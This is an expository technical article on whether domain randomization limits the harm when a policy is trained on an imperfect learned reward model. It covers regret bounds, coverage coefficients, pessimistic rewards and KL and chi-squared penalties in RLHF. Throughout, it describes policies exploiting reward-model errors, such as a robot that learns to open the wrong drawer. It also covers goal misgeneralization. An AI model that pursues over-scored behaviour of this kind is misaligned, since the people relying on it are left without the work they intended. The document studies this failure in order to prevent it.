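# Does training under wider conditions protect a policy from errors in its learned reward model?

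## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so engineers fit a *reward model* to human judgements or demonstrations and train the machine on the model's scores. Because the data is limited, the model can be wrong on cases unlike those it was fitted to. *Domain randomization*, a technique from robotics, trains one machine in many randomly varied versions of its surroundings so that it also works in new ones. The question is whether this variety also limits the harm from the reward model's errors.

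A robot arm might be trained in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward model scoring camera images of each attempt against the written instruction. Its owners then install it in a kitchen where the cabinet, lighting and camera angle are unlike any in the simulation or the reward model's training data. The arm may fumble, or it may smoothly open the wrong drawer every time because the reward model gave wrong drawers high scores during training.

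The wrong-drawer failure in this story has happened in practice. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a drawer-opening robot in simulation against Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robot video. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The same training with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete as the reward raised successes by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures, so the problem was Robometer's reward, not the task or the training method. The problem carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training against Robometer and in 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

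### Environment, policy, return and regret

An *environment* consists of the situations (states) that can arise, the actions available in them, and a rule for how likely each next state is after each action. A *policy* is the machine's way of choosing actions, given what it has observed so far. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* is the reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average over an episode in environment $e$:

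$$J(\pi, e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The *true reward* is the score that the designers would give if they could judge every case correctly. *Regret* is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. If the best policy would open the right drawer in 95 attempts out of 100 and the trained one manages 60, the regret is 0.35 successes per attempt. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses this gap, measured in the real environment, to evaluate policies trained in simulation. Training with a learned reward model pushes up the return as calculated by that model, while regret depends on the true reward.

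### Where a reward model gets its scores

Engineers fit reward models to several kinds of data, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them. The first is progress in successful demonstrations, where frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video gets the target value $t/T$. The second is success labels, which are 1 for the final frame and 0 for all earlier ones. The third is comparisons between two videos with the same instruction, where the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better. Comparisons make failed attempts usable because people only have to judge that a failure was worse than a success, not how much progress it made. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, uses only demonstrations. It searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour more probable than the alternatives.

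All of these methods constrain the scores only where there are data. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, if people who mean "keep liquids away from electronics" demonstrate keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, "avoid laptops" fits the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations with the same cup and laptop will not settle which is right. Second, even without this ambiguity, a reward model fitted to scenes with a paintbrush may give more or less arbitrary scores to scenes with modelling clay, because nothing in its data fixed them. Policy training also produces unfamiliar cases because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a robot that is still exploring fails in ways that the demonstrators never did.

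One safeguard is to measure the reward model's accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between that accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies on three simulated tasks. They also tested 22 vision-language models (systems that take images and text together) as reward models for real robot episodes, and none did well across all tasks. A reward model that is accurate on average can still make the errors that matter. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most failures made little progress and were easy to score low, so they raised the overall figure and hid the few that Robometer could not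 distinguish from successes.

Those few matter because of what optimization does with them. Training commonly includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under that penalty reweights each possible attempt $\tau$ by its score $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty. When the penalty is heavy, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both therefore grew at the expense of the fumbled attempts, although Robometer did not even prefer the wrong drawer. When the penalty is light, the very highest scores dominate, and if an error sits at the top of the scale the policy moves there and true success falls.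 The exponential responds to the score alone, so an undeserved 0.61 attracts the policy as strongly as a deserved one.

### Domain randomization

Engineers who use domain randomization first build a simulator and calibrate it roughly against the physical system. They then list the settings they cannot pin down, such as friction, masses, lighting or camera position, and choose a range and a probability distribution for each. For example, *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper, multiplies joint stiffness and damping by a random factor between 0.3 and 3.0 and adds noise to the robot's joint readings and motor commands at every control step. In the standard procedure, the computer draws a new combination of settings at the start of each episode without revealing it to the policy. The policy acts and collects its reward, and the learning algorithm uses all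 these episodes to update a single policy. The engineers then put that policy on the real robot with no further training. Chen and colleagues stress that the policy should have memory, because it can then infer the friction from how things move during the episode and adapt.

The objective is the average return over the sampled environments:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\big[J(\pi, e)\big]$$

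where $p$ is the distribution that the engineers chose. The outer average is the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, as Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues (2021) note in *Distilled Domain Randomization*. They also warn that a distribution chosen too wide can stop the policy from learning anything useful. Being an average, the objective tolerates bad spots: Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, observe that a policy may give up performance at some settings to gain more at others.

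The idea goes back at least to Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997). Jakobi randomly varied every simulator feature that had no dependable counterpart in reality, so that robot controllers relying on such a feature would fail in some trials and be selected against. Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They randomly varied textures, lights and camera positions, reasoning that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. Their detector, trained on simulated images, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

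Jakobi stipulated that the criterion that scores the controllers must be set up correctly. When the score comes from a reward model, his reasoning also applies to that model's errors. An error that appears in some training environments but not others (an *environment-specific error*) is unreliable in his sense, and a policy that depends on it will do badly in the remaining environments. An error that appears in all or nearly all of them (a *shared error*) is reliable, so randomization gives the policy no reason to avoid relying on it.

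### Two places where variety can enter

Engineers can vary the environments in which the policy trains while keeping the reward model fixed, which is what "domain randomization" usually means. They can also vary the environments that the reward data come from, which changes the scores. Liang and colleagues did the latter when they assembled over a million robot and human recordings, with 21 types of robot, and prioritized variety of viewpoint, scene and robot body over quantity. Both approaches go by names like "diverse training", so they are easy to confuse, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

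If only the policy's environments vary, every new table texture, lamp or camera position produces new images for the reward model to score, and some of them will be unlike any in its training data. (Randomizing friction has a smaller effect, since it changes the images only through the resulting motion.) Varying the environments therefore reduces how much the policy can gain from environment-specific errors, but also gives the reward model more inputs on which it could be wrong.

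In a second task from Luo and colleagues, a small change in the training conditions had a large effect, even though the reward model stayed fixed. The robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy, and its starting policy chose between the cubes by position. When the decoy was near-red and in the second position, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from that position whichever cube they used, and wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% with training. When training mixed near-red and blue decoys, with the target in the same place, wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero. Robometer's scores depended more on the cube itself when the decoy was blue. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, the blue cases outweighed the near-red ones.

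This is encouraging but limited evidence. The target stayed in the first position throughout that mixture, so a policy that had learned only to take the first cube would have done just as well.

### Three ways to fail in a new place

When the robot performs badly in the new kitchen, the simplest explanation is a capability failure. For example, the drawer is stiffer than any in training, so the gripper slips and the drawer doesn't open.

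In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the standard example, a video-game agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the end of the level during training. The agent learns to run to the end of the level, whether or not the coin is there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise the case counts as a capability failure.

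The remaining possibility is that the training reward itself was wrong, as it was for the wrong drawer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between a flawed specification and one that several goals fit equally well until the situation changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together. They are particularly easy to confuse when the reward is learned, because the reward model that learned "avoid laptops" from the coffee-cup demonstrations made the same kind of mistake as the coin-chasing agent, but made it while the reward was being learned. A policy trained on that model's scores may then pursue exactly what it was rewarded for.

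Comparing the learned score with the true outcome and running a control on the correct reward, as in the drawer experiment, both help to tell the cases apart. If wrong-drawer openings persist under the correct reward, the reward model cannot be the whole explanation. Domain randomization began as a remedy for capability failures. It can plausibly help with goal misgeneralization too, since moving the coin around makes "run to the end" a losing strategy. It is much less clear that it helps against a wrong reward, because the same faulty model scores the extra environments.

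### Two kinds of coverage

*Environment coverage* means that the deployment environment, or one close to it, appears in training with enough probability. For the robot arm, some of the simulated kitchens would have to resemble the real one. Chen and colleagues assume that the simulator's set of environments includes the real one, and that the reward is known.

*Reward-data coverage* means that the situations a policy visits are well represented in the data used to train the reward model. The coverage coefficient in the proofs measures it. Because it depends on the policy as well as the data, it can deteriorate during training as the policy moves towards situations that were rare or absent when people labelled the data. One kind of coverage does not guarantee the other. A simulator might contain a near-copy of the new kitchen while the reward data contain no cabinet with several similar drawers.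 In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer openings rose in the same simulated task that the policy had trained on, so a closer match between training and deployment could not have prevented them.

### The kinds of evidence

Proofs can bound the regret under certain coverage conditions, but a real system may not meet those conditions. In small simulated worlds, researchers can compute the best policy and the true reward exactly, so they can check whether a bound is close to the actual regret or far above it. Maze experiments can examine in more detail how much variety is enough to correct a mistaken goal. When the training reward in these experiments is correct, they provide evidence about reward model errors only by analogy.

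In robot experiments, an observer can check the physical outcome, such as which drawer opened, but the samples are small. The hardware comparison above used three training runs per reward, with 40 trials each. For language models, "environment" needs a broader meaning. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) randomizes the conditions for models that call outside software, with noisy text in place of sensor noise, temporary service errors in place of mechanical ones, and irrelevant tools in place of visual clutter. Such experiments can show whether behaviour holds up under disturbance. Regret is much harder to measure for language models, because for many open-ended requests nobody has the true reward to compare against.

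## Proofs: how an error in the learned reward becomes a loss for the policy

A policy's loss from errors in its reward model depends on how far its behaviour departs from the reward data. A short derivation gives an upper limit on this loss in a single environment. With randomized training, every quantity in the derivation becomes an average over environments.

### The quantities in the bound

Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned one. Suppose a policy $\pi$ runs for many episodes while an observer counts how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, giving later steps less weight according to the discount $\gamma$. Scaled to add up to 1, these counts form the policy's visit distribution $d^\pi(s,a)$, and its return is

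$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps.

The reward data have a distribution of their own, $\mu(s,a)$. The bound needs the reward model's average error on those data and the policy's coverage coefficient:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big| \qquad\qquad C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

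A coefficient of 1 means that the policy visits everything exactly as often as it appears in the data. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever visits something missing from the data. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) calls the ratio concentrability and takes its worst case over all policies in a class and all time steps.

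No situation is more than $C^\pi$ times as frequent under the policy as in the data, so the reward model's average error along the policy's path is at most $C^\pi\varepsilon$.

### The bound, line by line

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the learned reward. Adding and subtracting each policy's learned return splits the regret into three parts:

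$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{under-scoring of the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{never positive}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{over-scoring of the learned policy}}$$

The middle part is never positive because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of all policies, including $\pi^*$. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. Each remaining part is an average reward error along one policy's path, so

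$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r-\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat r - r]}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(C^{\pi^*} + C^{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves the same split for language models, treating each response to a prompt as one action. In practice, training rarely finds the exact optimum for the learned reward. If the policy's learned return falls short of that optimum by $\delta$, the middle part of the split is at most $\delta$ and the bound grows by $\delta$.

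### A model that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. In ordinary situations a robot earns 0.99 per step, and the reward model predicts this correctly. In one rare region, such as when the gripper is pulling the wrong drawer, the true reward is 0 but the model predicts 1. That region makes up 0.1% of the reward data, so the average error is 0.001, and the model would look very accurate on held-out examples.

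Suppose a policy can spend at most half its time in the region. A policy that spends the full half there collects $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.995$ per step of learned reward, slightly more than the 0.99 for staying out, so training favours it. Its true reward is 0.495 per step, a loss of about 0.5. Its coverage coefficient is $0.5/0.001 = 500$. The best policy never enters the region and, if it otherwise behaves like the data, has a coefficient of about 1. The bound is therefore $(1 + 500) \times 0.001 = 0.501$ per step, slightly above the actual loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the full regret is 49.5 and the bound is 50.1.

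Other ways of measuring the mismatch give the same answer in this example. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the gap between a policy's learned score and its true score by multiplying a coefficient by the reward model's root-mean-square error. The coefficient is the root-mean-square of the ratio $d^\pi/\mu$ over the reward data. In the example it is only about 16, but the root-mean-square error is 0.032, so the product is again 0.5. A paper with a smaller coefficient therefore does not necessarily give a better guarantee.

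The full bound also includes a sampling error that shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but the reward term does not depend on that number. Similarly, more simulated episodes would not correct the robot's reward model.

### Why the learned policy's coefficient is the dangerous one

In the bound, errors do harm only where the reward model under-scores the best policy's path or over-scores the learned policy's path. If the reward model in the example had instead under-scored the rare region by 1, $\varepsilon$ would be the same, but the error would have drawn no policy there and caused no loss.

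The task and the true reward determine the best policy, regardless of the reward model's errors. Engineers can keep the best policy's coefficient low by collecting examples of good behaviour, without knowing where the reward model will fail. The learned policy does depend on those errors, because training selects it for its high learned return. Among policies of similar true quality, training favours those that the reward model overrates, and these often lie where data are scarce.

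A guarantee given before training therefore has to cover every policy that training might select. This is much harder than covering one good policy, and spreading the data evenly is not enough. If the data is spread evenly over 1,000 state-action pairs, a policy that stays at one pair has a coefficient of 1,000, so the average error has to be well below 0.001 for the bound to be useful.

Xie and colleagues define *coverability* as the lowest value the worst coefficient could take if someone designed the data with full knowledge of the environment. It never exceeds the number of state-action combinations and can be far smaller. In a video game observed through raw pixels, it depends on the number of underlying game states, not the number of possible images. This suggests that randomized textures and lighting need not raise a robot's coefficient if the reward data come from the same randomized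 images. If the data come only from plain images, the coefficient can be infinite.

### Rewards that err only on the low side

Suppose that the engineers had an estimate $\underline r$ that never exceeds the true reward, and trained $\hat\pi$ on that. No policy's learned return could then exceed its true return, so the over-scoring term would be zero or negative, and the learned policy's coefficient would disappear from the bound:

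$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r - \underline r]}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{C^{\pi^*}\,\underline\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\underline\varepsilon$ is the average amount by which the estimate falls short on the reward data. The only coverage that still matters is that of the best policy. This approach is called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning.

The usual construction subtracts a margin $b$ from the learned reward, where $b$ is at least as large as the model's error at each point. The reduced reward never exceeds the true reward and falls below it by at most $2b$. The regret is then at most the average of $2b$ along the best policy's path, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

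Caution protects against scores that are too high, but it also gives up real rewards that the data do not support. In the example, scoring the rare region at 0 removes the whole loss. But suppose the region's true reward were 1 and ordinary situations were worth 0.2. The best policy would spend half its time in the region and earn 0.6 per step. A policy trained on the cautious estimate would stay out and earn 0.2, a loss of 0.4 per step.

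Finding a valid margin is the harder problem, because the margin has to be large enough on inputs where nobody has measured the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a predictor can be perfect on its training data and arbitrary elsewhere unless some assumption connects the two. Engineers sometimes fit several reward models and use their disagreement as the margin, but this fails wherever all the models make the same mistake. The lowest possible reward is always a safe estimate, so assigning it to every unfamiliar input would work if there were a reliable way to recognize them.

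Strictly, the estimate only needs to be low enough on average along the learned policy's path. This weaker condition helps little because the path is unknown until training ends. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, write that measuring reward uncertainty efficiently is perhaps the greatest obstacle to using pessimism in language models. Earlier methods with guarantees either assumed that the policy depends on known features in a simple linear way or had to depart from the theory to run on large models.

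### Language models: global and partial coverage

In training from human feedback, the reward model learns from comparisons between responses written by a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy usually starts as a copy of that reference model. Treating a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action removes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the prompts used for labelling and for training the policy come from the same source, the coverage coefficient is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

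The proofs usually assume that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their true rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Comparisons therefore cannot reveal a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. The constant cancels from the regret here because both policies answer the same prompts.

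*Global coverage* means that a single finite coefficient holds for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference model's least likely response. The coefficient must therefore be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and responses of 100 fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. Language models give almost every response some probability above zero, so the condition technically holds, but the coefficient is too large for the bound to be useful.

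*Partial coverage* requires a moderate coefficient only for policies near the reference model. Song and colleagues define "near" as within a given KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is $\beta$ times this divergence, and it can keep the policy within that distance.

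Tang and colleagues split the coverage coefficient into one factor for the difference between labelled and deployed prompts and another for the difference between the policies' responses. The two multiply, so a factor of 3 for prompts and 10 for responses allows up to 30 times the error. A KL penalty limits only the response factor. Widening the range of prompts while keeping the reward data fixed can raise the prompt factor.

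### Why the learned rewards must be bounded

A sufficiently high learned reward can outweigh any finite KL penalty. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, only two of which are covered by the reference data. As the learned reward for the third grows without limit, the trained policy puts nearly all its probability on that response, and the KL divergence also grows without limit. They therefore assume that every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$.

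With that assumption, the limit on the divergence follows in two steps. The trained policy has the best value of learned reward minus penalty, so it does at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty. The most it can gain in reward by moving is $2R'$, so it cannot have paid more than that:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

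Song and colleagues then show that the regret is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$, where $C$ is the coefficient for policies within this distance and $\varepsilon_2$ is the average squared reward error on the reference model's responses. This regret compares the trained policy with the best policy when both are scored by true reward minus the penalty, so it does not count any true reward lost because of the penalty.

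Bounding the rewards is easy, and engineers routinely do it by clipping or rescaling, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A policy can stay within that limit while giving all its probability to a response that the reference model writes about twice in a billion attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so they have to assume that it stays reasonably small.

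The penalty also has to cover responses outside the recorded data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It controls the distance from the reference model only on recorded responses, so the policy can shift probability to unrecorded ones. Song and colleagues prove that DPO therefore needs global coverage, whereas partial coverage can be enough for training that samples fresh responses. They also tested DPO with an added KL penalty on fresh samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning still achieved higher win rates, and the researchers concede that their theory may not explain all of its advantage.

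Using several reference models can widen coverage when they generate the reward data, but not necessarily when training penalizes distance from them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the best policy under such a penalty. That policy starts from a weighted geometric mean of the models, so a response stays rare if any one of them gives it almost no probability. If the reward data come from several models and one of them generates a tenth of the responses, the data contain each of its typical responses at least a tenth as often as that model produces it.

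### A penalty strong enough to act as caution

Huang and colleagues asked whether incomplete data make a fall in true quality during training unavoidable, or whether the algorithm contributes to it. They conclude that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Their alternative adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself.

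Suppose that the reference model writes a certain kind of bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and that the reward model scores it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty writes the bad response about 96% of the time, compared with about 0.9% under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty. In general, for rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL penalty allows a response to become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, or about 22,000 times here. The combined penalty limits this ratio to around $1 + R/\beta$, or 11. It would limit an equally rare good response just as much.

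The chi-squared penalty works as a margin for uncertainty because its size tracks how badly accuracy on the reference model's responses can transfer to the new policy. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of true reward is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}}$$

where $V$ limits the range of the rewards implied by the policy. In this formula $C^{\pi^*}$ averages the probability ratio over the best policy's responses instead of taking its maximum. The learned policy's coefficient is absent, as in the cautious-reward argument. The result also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. The reference model covers itself perfectly, so with enough data the trained policy cannot end up much worse than where it started.

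Two difficulties remain. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows from about 7 at $R = 1$ to over 22,000 at $R = 5$, because comparisons with a near-certain winner give little information about the size of the reward gap. The ideal $\beta$ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data.

### Using imperfect reward models to collect better data

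The results so far show that good coverage limits regret. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove a result in the opposite direction. Under a KL penalty, a policy with low regret must also cover the best policy. Their setting includes several existing reward models of unknown quality, perhaps built for another language or based on similarity to expert summaries, and a supply of new human comparisons. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they show that

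$$C(\pi^* \mid \pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}$$

The left side measures how well data generated by $\pi$ would cover the best policy. $J_\beta$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\kappa(z)$ grows roughly in proportion to $z$.

The penalty is essential because it makes the best policy spread its probability over many responses, so any policy close to it in value has to overlap with it. Without the penalty, a policy that always picks a slightly inferior response has almost no regret, but its data never contain the best response.

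This makes an imperfect reward model useful even if nobody knows where its errors are. If a policy trained on it performs well by human judgement, new comparisons of that policy's responses will cover what the best policy does. The result does not limit the harm from a faulty reward model that stays fixed, because the correction comes from the new human labels. The limit on the coefficient can also be very large. With $R = 1$ and a regret of 0.05, it is about 1.5 for $\beta = 1$ and about 240 million for $\beta = 0.1$.

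### When a reward model generalizes

Coverage coefficients can be too pessimistic because they treat every situation as separate. Suppose a response's true reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the data contain only two responses, with different mixtures of those features. These two responses are enough to determine both weights, and the weights give the correct reward for a third response that is not in the data, even though its coverage coefficient is infinite.

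Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features, using comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. When the researchers removed the shared features and treated each response separately, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any information about their quality.

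*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) requires the data to cover features rather than responses, and proves that the regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This requirement is more realistic, but the result relies on the model having the right features. If people care about something that the features leave out, more comparisons only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong answer. The paper warns that ignoring this possibility in safety-critical work could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

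### Which assumptions engineers can check

| Assumption | In words | Can engineers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small average error | The reward model is accurate on data like its own | Partly. Held-out comparisons test its rankings, but Tang and colleagues note that they usually do not reveal its error against the true reward |
| Coverage of the best policy | The reward data include what the best policy would do | Only indirectly, for example with expert demonstrations, since nobody has the best policy |
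| Coverage of the learned policy | Training does not move the policy far beyond the reward data | Partly, after training. Language models give probabilities for sampled responses, but nobody can examine all possible responses |
| Bounded learned reward | No score exceeds a fixed limit | Yes. Clipping guarantees it |
| Cautious reward | No learned score exceeds the true reward | Spot checks can disprove it but cannot confirm it |
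| Bradley–Terry choices | One true reward explains people's choices, apart from random variation | Partly. Consistent cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, would contradict it |
| Correct model class | The reward model or policy is able to represent the right answer | Rarely. Poor results can expose a failure, but good results on familiar data do not rule one out |

The proofs establish sufficient conditions, so if their assumptions hold, the regret cannot exceed the bound, even when the errors occur where they do the most harm. If the assumptions fail, the policy may still do well, because the errors may occur where no policy gains from them. Calculating the bound for a real robot or language model also requires measurements of $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which the proofs cannot supply.

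Once a policy exists, engineers can check for over-scoring more directly by running the policy, randomly sampling its steps, and asking people to compare the outcomes with the learned scores. In the worked example, about half of 100 sampled steps would fall in the over-scored region, whereas 100 random examples from the reward data would most likely include none from that region.

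## Proofs: what randomized training guarantees when the reward is learned

Chen and colleagues prove that a policy trained only in simulation, using domain randomization over physics, can do almost as well in the real world as the best possible policy, provided that the real world is among the simulated environments. They assume the reward is known. The proof also works with a learned reward, but then it only guarantees a high score under that reward, which a policy can get by exploiting an error in it.

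### The theorem for a known reward

The simulator is a set of $M$ environments with the same states and actions but different rules for what happens next, such as one for each possible drawer stiffness. One of them, $e^*$, behaves exactly like the real world, but the engineers do not know which. An episode lasts $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting, so the return $J(\pi, e)$ lies between 0 and $H$. The randomized policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest return averaged equally over the $M$ environments.

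The theorem assumes that training finds the exact best policy among the candidates, which include policies whose actions can depend on everything seen so far in the episode. Under this assumption, it gives an upper bound on the *sim-to-real gap*, the randomized policy's regret in the real environment.

The theorem also needs mistakes to be reversible. In every environment, there must be a way to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. This number $D$ is the diameter. With these conditions,

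$$\text{Gap} \;\le\; c\,D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. A policy could lose as much as $H$ over an episode, but the bound grows only in proportion to $\sqrt H$, apart from the logarithm. The loss per step therefore shrinks as episodes get longer, and an episode four times as long roughly halves it.

The proof is difficult because all we know about the randomized policy is that its average return is the highest. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a second policy whose behaviour they can analyse. It starts by acting as if the real environment were the most rewarding one in the set. When the observed transitions differ too much from those expected in that environment, it discards that environment and switches to the most rewarding of those left. In every environment, its gap is at most some $B$ of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$.

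The randomized policy has at least as high an average return, so its average gap is also at most $B$. Gaps cannot be negative, so in the worst case the gap in the real environment equals the total across all environments, $MB$. With 10 environments, an average gap of 50 could mean a gap of 500 in the real one and none in the others. Multiplying $B$ by $M$ gives the $M^3$ under the square root.

The bound is very loose for realistic episode lengths. With 10 environments, a diameter of 10 and $c = 1$, it falls below $H$, the largest possible loss, only when an episode exceeds about 1.7 million steps. The theorem shows that the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer, but engineers cannot use it to predict a particular robot's loss.

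Chen and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable. For any policy, even one with memory, there is a set of $M$ environments and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. This result requires at least 100 environments, episodes of at least $DM$ steps, and some further conditions. In the proof's example, one of $M$ candidate actions is slightly better than the rest, and the policy has to use up steps finding it. The lower bound shows that growth with $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable. The upper bound is larger by a factor of about $M\sqrt D$, so its heavy dependence on $M$ might be avoidable.

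The upper bound is much smaller if the environments are easy to tell apart. Suppose that for every pair of environments there is some state and action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least $\delta$ in total. A policy can then go to those states, test which environment it is in, and behave optimally for the rest of the episode. The bound then grows only with powers of $\log H$, but it also contains a factor of $1/\delta^4$, so halving $\delta$ makes it at least 16 times as large.

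### Drawing an environment near the real one

Simulators usually draw friction or stiffness from a continuous range, so the chance of drawing exactly $e^*$ is zero. For infinitely many environments, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Gap} \;\le\; c\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H N)}}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon\right)$$

Here $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability that training draws an environment within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and $L$ limits how much the randomized policy's return can change with distance inside that neighbourhood. Both $d$ and $N$ measure how complicated the set of environments is. Roughly, $d$ is the number of informative observations needed before an environment's remaining behaviour becomes predictable, and $N$ is the number of environments needed to approximate the whole set.

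The probability $\nu_\epsilon$ measures environment coverage. With $M$ equally likely environments it is $1/M$, which gives the factor $M$ again. Widening the training range can loosen the bound considerably. If engineers double the range of five independent settings and draw uniformly from each, the chance of drawing a combination near the real one falls by a factor of 32, and the main term of the bound grows at least 32-fold. The wider range is still worthwhile if the real values were outside the original one.

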